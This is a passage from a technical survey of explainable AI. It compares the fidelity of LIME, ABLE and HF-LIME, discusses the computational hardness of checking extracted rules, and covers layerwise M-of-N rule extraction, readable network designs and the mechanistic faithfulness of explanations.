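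The experiment also shows that other measures are poor indicators of this kind of fidelity. On the credit data, LIME's linear models had an average R² of about 0.7 and classified over 94 percent of the test cases as the network did, though the base rate may account for part of that agreement. Their fidelity by CLEAR's measure was 12 percent. In one run on the income data, CLEAR's own regressions had an R² of 0.97 and got 98 percent of classifications correct, but only 59 percent of their predicted changes were within the tolerance.

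CLEAR's measure considers changes to only one feature at a time, although a refused applicant might find it easier to change two features slightly. It also applies the same absolute tolerance whatever the size of the true change. If the regression predicts 0.54 for a true change of 0.3, the prediction passes despite being 80 percent too high, while a prediction of 3.3 for a true change of 3 fails.

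### The case against LIME

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb rely on this experiment when they charge that local explanation systems found in many AI toolboxes, and used by consultancy firms, can be shown to reach very low fidelity. They single out LIME as a popular example, and want all methods of explanation to adopt CLEAR's way of measuring fidelity. The only evidence they cite for the charge is the CLEAR paper, which d'Avila Garcez co-wrote.

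That evidence comes from one demanding test on five small data sets. In that test, LIME's linear models were bad at predicting which change to a single feature would flip a decision. Whether this amounts to low fidelity depends on what a local explanation is for. White and d'Avila Garcez anticipate the objection that it is unfair to judge LIME by a task it was not designed for, and answer that the test is appropriate for anyone who accepts Woodward's account of explanation.

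Ribeiro and colleagues had instead tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews, limiting them to ten features for any one review, so they knew which features each model used. LIME's explanations recovered over 90 percent of these features. A list of the right features can be valuable even if the coefficients are poor guides to the decision boundary. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 participants mentioned snow as a possible factor, and afterwards 25 did. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

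A person refused a loan usually needs more than a list of the factors that mattered. Being correctly told that income mattered doesn't help them decide whether to reapply after a pay rise of 3,000 dollars.

Another defence of LIME is that bad settings are to blame. White and d'Avila Garcez gave LIME 15,000 artificial inputs and tried several kernel widths between 1.5 and 4, but none narrower. Laugel and colleagues did try narrower kernels. They scored LIME's agreement with the teacher in a small ball around each input, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Over four real data sets, LIME averaged 0.76 with its default width and 0.77 with a width tuned to each data set.

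A change in sampling helped much more. Laugel and colleagues looked for the nearest point at which the decision flips, then drew the samples around that point instead of around the input. This raised the average to about 0.9. In the alarm example, a straight line fitted at the nearest point of the circle would predict a temperature increase of 1.94, close to the true 1.90. For pressure it would predict 5.8, which is better than 7.2 but still almost twice the true value of 3, because a straight line stays close to a curve only over a short distance.

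Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2016, writing that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggested estimating the fit on LIME's own samples and showing it to the user. This check would expose many bad explanations, but not the one in the alarm example, where R² was 0.98.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many variants of LIME, and recent evaluations suggest that the fit of the original is often mediocre. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran LIME five times on a random forest's prediction for each of 120 people in the Adult income data. The median R² was 0.545, so the typical linear model accounted for little more than half of the variation in the forest's output across the weighted samples.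 R² was below 0.5 for one explanation in five. With LIME's default setting, which sorts numerical features into bins, the median rose to 0.62.

Patel also ran KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations. The Shapley values plus the model's average output always equal its output for the input being explained, so this agreement doesn't show how well the explanation describes the model on other inputs.

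*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) achieves higher scores by using adversarial attacks, which look for the smallest change to an input that alters a network's decision. From each of 150 points near the input, one attack crosses the decision boundary and a second crosses back. ABLE then fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs of points, which lie close to the boundary on either side. Across 18 neural networks, the average R² was 0.906 for the best version of ABLE and 0.502 for LIME. LIME's results varied from 0.026 for one network to 0.946 for another.

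Part of the gap may come from averaging agreement over different neighbourhoods. Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on points close to the input, and each rival on points drawn by that rival's own sampling procedure. Khadka and colleagues also did not measure how accurately any method locates the boundary, which ABLE is designed to do.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tested all methods on the same kind of sample. Their method, HF-LIME, draws samples from a ball around the input and fits a piecewise linear model to them. They measured the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the fitted model's outputs and the teacher's. Over five data sets, three types of teacher and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's error was on average 65 percent lower than LIME's and 32 percent lower than LEMON's. LEMON samples in the same way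 as HF-LIME but fits a plain linear model.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that LIME's default kernel width, three quarters of the square root of the number of features, is too large for its explanations to be truly local. For a neural network trained on wine data, LIME's error was 0.064 at a width of 0.1 and 0.499 at the default width of about 2.7. Some of this difference is expected, because a network's output usually changes little over a very small area and is then easy to predict. A narrower width can also increase the error. For a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic model) on liver data, LIME's error was 0.449 at a width of 0.3 and 0.025 at the default.

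LIME's worst result was an error of 0.985, for a neural network on breast cancer data at the default width. A model that always predicted 0.5 could not have an error above 0.5. A least-squares fit should not do worse than a constant on the kind of samples it was fitted to, so the error probably comes from a mismatch between LIME's samples and the test samples. Shrestha and colleagues generated the test samples with the same procedure that LEMON and HF-LIME use for their training samples, which gives those two methods an advantage.

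Results for LIME from different studies may not describe the same explanations, because the studies used different settings. Patel used 5,000 samples for each explanation, while *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 with a kernel width of 0.1.

A good fit also doesn't make an explanation stable. When Patel replaced each person's age with one of three values before passing it to the forest, LIME's coefficient for age typically changed by about three times as much as it does between two runs on the same input. The median R² fell only from 0.545 to 0.544.

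Other studies avoid the question of the neighbourhood by removing the features that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how the model's output changes. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, warns that such measures have severe limitations. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), for example, LIME and SHAP explanations of an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, both scored about 0.62 whether the test removed three features or 82. The test therefore could not be used to distinguish good rankings from bad ones on that model.

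## Why compact and complete rules are hard to obtain

Explaining decisions one at a time is partly a way to avoid long global explanations. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb see the main difficulty of explainable AI as efficiently extracting knowledge that is compact as well as correct and complete. This is difficult partly because some functions have no short description in the chosen language, and partly because even a short rule can take a lot of computing time to check against a network. In deep networks, the hidden units also may not represent anything that a short rule can express.

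### Short in one language, long in another

Suppose a neuron has 21 yes-or-no inputs and switches on when at least 11 of them are on. A single M-of-N rule describes it completely, but the same description in "and" rules takes 352,716 rules with 11 conditions each, and no shorter list is both sound and complete. When exactly 11 inputs are on, a sound rule that covers this case has to mention all 11, because a rule that left one out would also cover the case in which that input is off and only ten are on. Each of the 352,716 ways of choosing 11 inputs from 21 therefore needs its own rule. Odense (2019) uses the general version of this count in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, where an M-of-N rule becomes one "and" rule for each way of choosing M conditions from N.

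Parity is worse, because if a unit is on when an odd number of its 20 inputs are on, changing any single input changes the output. A sound "and" rule therefore has to include all 20 inputs, so it covers only one combination of values. Half of the 1,048,576 combinations have an odd number of inputs on, so covering them takes 524,288 rules. Ten pairs of M-of-N conditions can express parity, though a single condition can't: "at least 1 but not 2, or at least 3 but not 4", and so on up to "at least 19 but not 20".

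| Language | At least 11 of 21 | Odd number of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" rules for when the unit is on | 352,716 | 524,288 |
| Questions in a decision tree | 705,431 | 1,048,575 |
| Questions if branches can rejoin | 121 | 39 |
| M-of-N conditions | 1 | 20 |

The tree is so large because its branches never rejoin, so it repeats the same tests in many places. For the 11-of-21 neuron, only the numbers of inputs that were on and off so far matter at any point. A diagram that merges all branches with the same two counts needs only 121 tests. For parity, the diagram only has to record whether the number of inputs that were on so far is odd or even.

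A study that reports thousands of rules may have found a complicated network or used an unsuitable language. But no language makes every function short. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible functions. In any language, fewer than one in a thousand of them can have a description shorter than 1,048,566 bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than functions. Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and the file that stores a small network describes its function in far fewer bits than that. But the function may not have a short description in a language that people like to read.

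With numerical inputs, a complete, finite list of rules may not exist. Suppose a unit has two inputs, x and y, between 0 and 1, and switches on when x + y is more than 1. If each condition can only compare one input with a threshold, a list of sound rules has to approximate the sloping boundary with a staircase. If every pair of values is equally likely, the single rule "x > 0.5 and y > 0.5" misses a quarter of all inputs. With 49 rules and evenly spaced thresholds, the share missed falls to 1 percent, but no finite list reduces it to zero.

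This problem is solved if conditions can be weighted sums, since "x + y > 1" is then a rule. But a condition that adds up 30 features with different weights is no easier to read than a neuron, because a neuron computes the same thing.

### A short rule can be hard to check

Checking whether a rule is sound for a single unit takes one pass through the weights, as in Craven's worst-case check. In a network with hidden layers, the same input value can be unfavourable for one hidden unit and favourable for another, so there is no obvious worst case to test.

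Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that checking whether a rule holds for every input that meets its conditions is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Here the proof is a counterexample, an input that meets the rule's conditions but gets a different output. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would provide a fast method for every problem in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

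Wurm's proof uses 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes all the clauses true. Wurm turns the formula into a network in three steps:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Two hidden units measure how close it is to true and to false. One is at 1 when the input is 1 and falls to 0 as the input falls to 0.5. The other is at 1 when the input is 0 and falls to 0 as the input rises to 0.5. The two are never above 0 together, so a variable can't count as both true and false.
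2. Each clause becomes a unit that adds up the values of its three terms and caps the total at 1.
3. The output unit adds up the clause units, subtracts the number of clauses minus 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. It reaches 1 only if every clause unit is at 1.

The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". This rule is true exactly when no choice of values satisfies the formula.

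A formula with shorter clauses shows how this works. For "a or b" and "not a", the choice a = 0 and b = 1 sets both clause units to 1. The output is 2 − 1 = 1, so the rule is false. If we add the clause "not b", no choice satisfies all three clauses, so the output is 0 for every input and the rule is true. Anyone who could quickly check such rules for any network could therefore quickly solve 3SAT.

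The result also holds for M-of-N rules, for conditions on weighted sums, and for statements that raising certain inputs never turns an approval into a refusal. The 1998 ordering method relies on facts of this last kind.

Wurm shows that the problem is no harder than co-NP by using the same property that NN2Rules depends on. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the whole network is linear, and standard methods can quickly find a counterexample or rule one out. The difficulty is the number of cases. A network with 60 hidden units has more than a billion billion possible on-off patterns, though many may never occur.

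The same construction shows that finding the shortest complete description of a network is hard. The shortest description of when the output reaches 1 is "never" if the formula has no solution, and otherwise it must include at least one rule. So a fast method that always found the shortest description would also solve 3SAT.

#### Sets of rules without a network

Wurm also considers what a set of rules implies without reference to a particular network. He calls the set consistent if some network satisfies all the rules, and exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for each input. The three approval rules for the loan network are consistent, and adding the rule for refusals makes them exhaustive. Two rules that give different outputs for the same applicant are inconsistent, so whoever extracted them made a mistake.

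Checking either property is at least as hard as any problem in co-NP, whether the rules use thresholds on inputs, M-of-N conditions or weighted sums. This is because the conditions can encode a 3SAT formula, so finding out whether two rules ever apply to the same input can require deciding whether that formula is satisfiable.

For ReLU networks with numerical inputs and outputs, Wurm proves the stronger result that a finite set of such rules, if consistent and exhaustive, can only describe a constant function. Suppose a network outputs its input x unchanged. A rule can state that if x is between 0.3 and 0.4, the output is also in that range, but another network could give slightly different outputs within the range and still obey the rule. Adding rules with narrower ranges limits how much the outputs can differ, but they can still differ. A network that only chooses between "approve" and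 "refuse" can avoid the problem, because a rule can give its exact output.

#### What worst-case results leave open

Wurm's theorem only excludes a method that checks rules quickly for every network, assuming, as is widely believed, that no fast method solves every 3SAT formula. It does not show that rules for a typical trained network are hard to check, because the networks in the proof encode logical puzzles and were not trained on data. Programs solve many large 3SAT formulas from industry even though the problem is hard in general, and checking rules may also be fast for many trained networks.

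The length of a set of rules also doesn't determine how hard each rule is to check. The rule in the proof is hard to check even though it fits on one line, while the 11-of-21 neuron has 352,716 rules that are each easy to check.

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb draw a practical conclusion. They consider a proof of soundness better than a measured fidelity, but because soundness normally comes with exponential complexity, they accept that a measurement may be all that is available.

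### Rules for the units of a deep network

A unit may not have a simple role, even if the rule language is suitable and computing time is unlimited. In networks like those Craven described, where concepts are patterns across many units, rules for single units could be long and inaccurate. Many researchers therefore concluded that weight-based extraction would not work for deep networks. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) tested this claim in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* by measuring how accurate a rule for a hidden unit can be at each level of complexity.

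Their rules describe a unit in terms of the layer directly below it. Since units have continuous values, each needs a threshold to turn it into a yes-or-no condition. The search goes through four steps:

1. Choose the threshold for the unit that provides the most information about the network's output.
2. For each of the unit's inputs, choose the threshold that provides the most information about whether the unit is above its own threshold. If the connecting weight is negative, negate the condition.
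3. Sort the conditions by the size of their weights, largest first.
4. For each N, take the first N conditions and try every M from 1 to N. Add the rules "always on" and "always off", and keep the best rule.

Sorting makes the search feasible. For a unit with 128 inputs, it leaves 8,258 candidates, compared with more than 10^40 if the conditions were chosen freely. The best M-of-N rule is always among the candidates that sorting leaves if the inputs can take every combination of values, but the search can miss it when the inputs are correlated, as they usually are in a trained network.

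The best rule R is the one with the lowest loss:

L(R) = E(R) + β × C(R)

E(R) is the error, the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree. C(R) is the complexity, and β determines how much complexity counts. To calculate C(R), Odense and d'Avila Garcez write the M-of-N rule as "and" rules and count the conditions, which gives M × (N choose M). They then compare the logarithm of this number with that of the longest possible M-of-N rule for a unit with n inputs:

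C(R) = log(M × (N choose M)) / log(K × (n choose K))

Here K is (n + 1)/2, rounded up. The result is 0 for a single condition and 1 for the longest rule.

In the loan network, n is 3 and K is 2, so the longest rule has 2 × 3 = 6 conditions. The correct rule, 2-of-{income, job, not debt}, has this length, so its complexity is 1. Its error is 0. The rule "income" has a complexity of 0 and is wrong for two of the eight applicants, an error of 0.25. The loss is therefore β for the correct rule and 0.25 for "income", so the search returns the correct rule if β is below 0.25 and "income" if β is above 0.25.

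The measure gives an 11-of-21 rule for a unit with 21 inputs the highest possible complexity, although the rule fits on one line. Odense defends this choice on the grounds that all M-of-N rules have the same form, so a shorter notation would benefit them all. But some would benefit far more than others. In M-of-N notation, 11-of-21 shrinks from almost 3.9 million conditions to 21, while 3-of-4 shrinks only from 12 to 4. The penalty may therefore reject some rules that people would find easy to understand.

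#### A check on small networks

When a search returns a poor rule for a unit, either no good rule exists for that unit or the search missed one. To tell which, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their M-of-N search with CORELS, a slower method that finds the best rules within set limits and isn't restricted to M-of-N form. On a network that evaluates cars, with rules of similar complexity, CORELS agreed with the first hidden layer 93.4 percent of the time and the M-of-N search 90.3 percent. For the second hidden layer, the figures were about 99 and 98.4 percent. The M-of-N search was also two or three percentage points lower on a network for the bacterium E. coli. CORELS ran out of memory on a network with only 25 hidden units, trained on the DNA promoter problem.

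For small networks, the search therefore seems to find rules fairly close to the best ones. CORELS can't confirm this for larger networks, where the comparison would be most useful.

#### Layer by layer

The main experiments used three networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, followed by a layer of 128 units and a final layer with one unit per digit. One network uses ReLUs in the convolutional layers and another uses tanh, an S-shaped curve. The third is based on an autoencoder. Its first three layers learned from unlabelled images, and only the final layer learned to recognise digits.

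In the ReLU and tanh networks, Odense and d'Avila Garcez considered only the final layer's rules both accurate and comprehensible. The 128-unit layer had the worst rules, which stayed inaccurate even without a penalty for complexity. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many of the inputs to each unit in this layer have too little effect individually to be included in a rule, but together often change the unit's state.

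Thresholds probably add to this. For the unit that switches on when x + y is more than 1, the method would choose a threshold of 0.5 for each input. Any rule built from "x > 0.5" and "y > 0.5" is then wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs, however complex it is, because those two conditions don't always determine whether x + y is more than 1.

The design and training of the network also make a difference. In the first three layers, rules for the tanh network could be much simpler than those for the ReLU network without a large increase in error. A tanh unit levels off at both ends, which may leave fewer inputs with a small influence. The autoencoder's hidden layers were generally easier still to describe, but its final layer had no accurate rule of any complexity. (The abstract of the paper nevertheless lists autoencoders among the networks with a highly explainable final layer.)

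Odense and d'Avila Garcez also extracted final-layer rules from two more networks, one for photographs of faces (Olivetti) and one for pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The table shows how often the rules agree with their units and the rules' average complexity, both without a penalty and with β = 0.1.

| Data set | Agreement, no penalty | Agreement, β = 0.1 | Complexity, no penalty | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
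|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Fashion MNIST | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Olivetti faces | 100% | 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.024 |

The reduction for MNIST is larger than it looks because the complexity scale is logarithmic. For a unit with 128 inputs, writing out the "and" rules takes more than 10^27 conditions at a complexity of 0.7, but only about 220 at 0.06, roughly as many as for a 3-of-9 rule. Agreement falls by less than one percentage point, which is small for such a large reduction.

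The agreement figures need some caution. Each output unit in the MNIST network stands for one digit and is on for only about a tenth of the images, so a rule that never fires would agree with it about 90 percent of the time. The figures are also averages over separate rules. If ten rules are each wrong for 1.3 percent of images, and never for the same image, then 13 percent of images get a wrong output from one of the rules. Agreement on the digit the network chooses could be lower or higher than the figures in the table, depending on how the ten rules are combined into one answer.

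Errors also build up when rules are chained from layer to layer. Odense and d'Avila Garcez gave each rule the real values from the layer below, so a mistake in one layer could not affect the next. But a complete explanation in terms of the image would have to chain the rules together, as DeepRED does. If 100 unit rules are each right 99 percent of the time and err independently, all 100 are right for only 37 percent of inputs, though not every mistake would change the final answer. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb report a similar build-up in deep belief networks, whose layers are trained separately. They take this as a sign that the knowledge in such networks is less modular than one would wish.

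How faithful the rules are to the network also depends on the inputs used to test them. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 MNIST images with an adversarial attack. The network misclassified all 1,000, while the most complex final-layer rules classified 376 correctly. The researchers see this as a possible defence against such attacks. But the rules fail to explain the network on at least 37.6 percent of these images, because they disagree with its answer, although they agree with its units 99.6 percent of the time on ordinary images.

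#### What the hidden layers show

Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that extracting rules may be impossible as a general way of explaining a network's internal logic. Their results support only the narrower claim that single units in these hidden layers have no good M-of-N rule with one threshold per input among the rules they searched. They acknowledge that a more thorough search might find simpler and more accurate rules. If concepts are patterns across many units, rules for single units are bound to be poor, and a method that starts from the patterns might do better.

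They propose a compromise that uses rules for the final layer and other methods, such as image highlights, to show what the relevant hidden units respond to. A reader learns very little from a rule such as "at least 3 of these 9 hidden units are active" without knowing what those units respond to. The other methods often give local explanations, so their fidelity needs testing too.

### Is a long list of rules any clearer than the network?

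A faithful description that runs to thousands of rules may be of little use to anyone. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb accept this objection for the model as a whole, and give the example of a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree is readable and amounts to a set of logical rules, yet people now count random forests among the models that need explaining.

They reply that the rules that fired still prove each decision, whereas tracing the activity through the network only shows that it produced those numbers. Three conditions can adequately explain a refusal to an applicant, even if they come from a list of 10,000 rules.

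This reply works best when few rules apply to each case and the rules are short. If 14 of the 21 inputs of the 11-of-21 neuron are on, 364 of its "and" rules fire, and each is an equally valid proof. Showing only one of them suggests that 11 particular inputs mattered and the other three did not. "At least 11 of the 21 were on" would be shorter and more informative. For parity, exactly one rule fires, and it lists all 20 inputs but does not show that the output depends only on whether the number of "on" inputs is odd.

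The proof also starts from the rules, so it guarantees that the network gave the same output only if the rule that fired is sound. Rules that only have high fidelity can produce a valid proof of an output the network didn't give. Even when the two outputs agree, the proof may not show how the network reached its output.

A long list of rules can be useful even if nobody reads it, because a program can search it. To find out whether the rules ever approve someone with a debt and no job, the program only has to check once whether each approval rule's conditions exclude such a person. Answering the same question for a ReLU network can be as hard as 3SAT. Some questions are hard even for a list of rules, such as whether every applicant with an income falls under at least one rule. The answers apply to the network only if the rules are sound and complete.

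D'Avila Garcez and Lamb would settle for local explanations where compact rules for the whole network can't be obtained. Local explanations don't help someone who wants to know in advance how a network will treat a group of people, because explanations of separate cases don't show what the cases have in common.

### Training networks that are easier to read

The alternative is to change the network. Soft weight-sharing did this in the 1990s by making weights easier to group, and two studies from 2026 go further.

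#### Networks that are formulas

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains networks that can be read directly as logical formulas. They use the logic of the Polish philosopher Jan Łukasiewicz, in which statements can be partly true, with values from 0 to 1:

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = x + y − 1, or 0 if this is negative
- x or y = x + y, or 1 if this is larger than 1

A neuron whose output is a weighted sum, cut off at 0 and 1, does the same kind of arithmetic. If every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and the bias has the right value, the neuron computes exactly an "and" or an "or" of its inputs, with a "not" wherever the weight is −1. A network made entirely of such neurons needs no separate student, because the formula and the network are the same function.

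Whole-number weights alone do not guarantee this. The loan network has weights of 1, 1 and −1. With a bias of −1, the neuron would be "income and job and not debt", and with a bias of 1 it would be "income or job or not debt". The loan decision needs a bias of 0, which gives neither formula. Like any M-of-N rule strictly between "and" and "or", it takes a longer formula with several connectives. Leandro's method splits such neurons into pairs of simpler ones when it can do so exactly. Otherwise, it keeps the closest approximation, whose fidelity then has to be measured.

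The main practical problem is getting the weights to whole numbers. Leandro tried three training methods, ten times each on six small data sets. The first uses a fast solver and shortcut connections that let a layer's input skip past it. Each point where a shortcut rejoins the main path is an exact "and" or "or" if its bias ends up at −1 or 0. This method reached whole-number weights in all ten runs on MONK-3, but in none on the breast cancer data. The second method rounds the weights throughout training, and the third adds penalties that pull them towards −1, 0 and 1. Both always ended with whole numbers.

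The loss of accuracy was large. On five of the six data sets, the penalty method gave the same answer for every case in all ten runs, so its accuracy serves as a baseline. On four of these, the best of the other methods beat the baseline by at most 3.3 percentage points on average. For heart disease, the other methods averaged 57.0 and 60.7 percent, compared with the baseline of 60.0. Craven and Shavlik's ordinary network was right for 84.5 percent of heart patients in 1995, though the tests are not strictly comparable.

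Individual runs can be much better. On MONK-3, an artificial problem about robots, one run produced the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where the terms stand for a particular shape and a particular colour. The formula is right for 97.2 percent of test cases, and Leandro describes it as the only one from the experiments that is exact without any approximation.

For heart disease, one run with the penalty method produced a formula that uses five of 22 features and is right for 85 percent of test patients. A clinician could check it by hand. But this run can't be typical, since each of the ten runs in the main comparison scored 60.0 percent.

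Some questions about a network are hard to answer even with an exact formula. Wurm proves that checking rules remains co-NP-complete for networks of simple on-off units whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1.

#### Networks with convenient curves

*Bern2Edge* (El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the network much less. Its main aim is to run networks on small, cheap chips, and readable rules are one of two ways it does so. It leaves the weights free but uses a Bernstein polynomial, a curve with a few learned coefficients, to turn each unit's weighted sum into its output. The method then divides each unit's range into intervals, using an even grid and the points where the curve turns or changes the direction of its bend, which a formula gives.

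A condition states that a weighted sum of the input features lies in one of these intervals, and a rule combines up to two or three such conditions. The program keeps a candidate rule if the network gives the same output for nearly all the training examples the rule covers. It then picks a small set of these rules that covers as many examples as possible. If several rules apply to an input, the program uses the one with the best record on the training data. If none applies, it uses a small decision tree.

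The table compares Bern2Edge with earlier methods on data from a gamma-ray telescope, with results averaged over five splits of the data. The two Bern2Edge rows differ in how strongly the program avoids overlapping rules.

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | 5,143 | 5.43 | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| ECLAIRE | 396 | 3.82 | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Bern2Edge, more overlap | 44 | 1.86 | 84.4% | 91.8% |
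| Bern2Edge, less overlap | 24 | 1.87 | 82.8% | 94.6% |

Bern2Edge is almost as accurate as ECLAIRE and has higher fidelity, with 44 rules instead of 396. It needs fewer rules partly because its conditions can express more. An ECLAIRE condition compares one feature with a threshold, while a Bern2Edge condition here can use a weighted sum of three features. The 44 rules mention features up to about 245 times in total, compared with about 1,500 times for ECLAIRE's rules. This is still a sixfold reduction, but each Bern2Edge condition is harder to understand, and the count excludes the decision tree.

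The fidelity figures may also measure agreement with different networks. El-Din and colleagues first distil the original network into a smaller one with Bernstein curves, then extract the rules from the smaller network. If fidelity is agreement with this smaller network, it doesn't directly measure agreement with the original. Suppose the two networks agreed on 95 percent of inputs. Rules that match the smaller one on 91.8 percent could then match the original on as few as 86.8 percent. Rule sets from a Bernstein network trained without distillation were about equally short, so the compactness comes mainly from the new type of network, and someone who has to explain an existing ReLU network can't count on it.

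The curves did not reduce accuracy, since the Bernstein networks were more accurate than ReLU networks of the same size in all nine comparisons, by 0.25 to 2.12 points. Accuracy fell when rules replaced the network. On the Adult income data, sets of 29 to 85 rules, with the decision tree as a fallback, were 1.2 to 2.6 points less accurate than the network.

The rules covered between 78 and 96 percent of the people in the Adult test data, depending on the settings. In one comparison, the fallback tree was right for 72.1 percent of the people whom no rule covered and the network for 71.9 percent, but the two agreed on only 87.7 percent of them. The network is thus wrong more often on the cases outside the rules, and the tree predicts the network's output relatively poorly there.

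Short rules make some proofs easier. El-Din and colleagues tested whether small measurement errors could change a decision, using telescope examples that the rules cover and classify correctly. For errors of up to 5 percent of each feature's standard deviation, they could prove that the decision would not change for 42.7 percent of the examples with the rules, 16.0 percent with the Bernstein network, and 12.4 percent with a comparable ReLU network. The guarantees for the rules help someone who runs the rules on a chip, but they don't apply to the network, whose output may differ from that of the rules at any of these points.

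El-Din and colleagues also put Bernstein curves into parts of TinyBERT, a small language model, and halved the width of those parts without losing accuracy, but they did not extract rules from it. The conditions in such rules would refer to the model's internal values instead of features like age or income, and the researchers expect the rules to mean little to a reader unless someone first works out what those values represent.

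## Agreement in answers and agreement in inner workings

A student can match its teacher on every possible input and still misdescribe how the teacher arrives at its outputs. Suppose two networks make the same decisions as the loan network but have different hidden units, each of which is either on (1) or off (0):

- Network A has units for "income or job", "income and job" and "debt". It approves if "income and job" is on, or if "income or job" is on and "debt" is off.
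- Network B has units for "income and job", "income and not debt" and "job and not debt". It approves if any of them is on.

Both networks approve an applicant exactly when at least two of the three favourable facts hold. The three "and" rules for approval, with refusal as the default, therefore have 100 percent fidelity to both networks. But the rules describe only network B's hidden units. The table shows the units' values for two applicants without debt, one with an income but no job and the other with a job but no income.

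| Hidden unit | Income only | Job only |
|---|---|---|
| A: income or job | 1 | 1 |
| A: income and job | 0 | 0 |
| A: debt | 0 | 0 |
| B: income and job | 0 | 0 |
| B: income and not debt | 1 | 0 |
| B: job and not debt | 0 | 1 |

Network A's hidden units have the same values for both applicants, so nothing in that layer can correspond to "income and not debt". The rule correctly describes network A's decisions but is not a step in its computation.

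This matters to an engineer who wants to change the network. Switching off B's unit for "job and not debt" makes B refuse applicants who have only a job, and changes no other decision. No single unit in A has this effect when switched off.

An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it agrees with the network's inner computation as well as its outputs. The three rules are mechanistically faithful to network B but not to network A.

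### The intervention test

Researchers test mechanistic faithfulness by changing a value inside the network and its counterpart in the explanation:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the network on the source and record the value of one hidden unit, or a group of units.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite that unit with the recorded value before the later layers do their work.
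4. Make the same swap in the explanation and compare the two outputs.

The share of base-source pairs for which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy. In effect, it is fidelity measured after interventions.

Suppose someone believes that network A's unit "income or job" is the counterpart of the rule "income and not debt". Let the base be an applicant with only a debt, and the source an applicant with only an income. The unit and the rule both have the value 1 for the source. If we set the rule's value to 1 for the base, the rules approve. But network A still refuses when we set the unit's value to 1, because its "debt" unit is on. The unit and the rule are therefore not counterparts, which we could not have found by comparing answers on ordinary applicants.

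By contrast, the output of network A's unit "income and job" matches that of the rule "income and job" for every pair. So an explanation can be mechanistically faithful in one part and not in another.

### Simplified transformers on new inputs

An explanation that leaves out part of the mechanism may fail on inputs for which that part matters. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) studied this in small transformers. Researchers often simplify a network's internal values before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues compared the outputs of the simplified networks with those of the originals.

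The first networks had two layers with one attention head each, and learned from 200,000 sequences to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. An attention head compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (the key), and takes the most information from the positions that match best. In these networks, the first layer appeared to work out the nesting depth, and the second used it to find the bracket that needed closing.

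Friedman and colleagues reduced the second layer's keys and queries to a few dimensions, chosen using 1,000 training sequences. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right but the simplified network often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified network would have underestimated the original.

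Another simplification made the head take information only from the best-matching position. This version stayed close to the original on unfamiliar patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on nesting deeper than in training. Someone who judged the original by this version would have overestimated its accuracy on deeper nesting.

Larger networks, trained to predict the next character of Java programs, showed a similar gap. Simplifying one head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The effect was greatest for words that had appeared earlier in the program. For one head, agreement on such words fell to 75 percent in Java and to as low as 61 percent in the other languages. That head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap, perhaps because programmers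 leave other clues about which bracket comes next.

These gaps are partly another example of how fidelity depends on the test inputs, but they also arise because the directions that vary most inside the network are not always the ones that matter most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With two dimensions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

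### Many explanations for one network

The intervention test ruled out one explanation of network A, but several incompatible explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to search very thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

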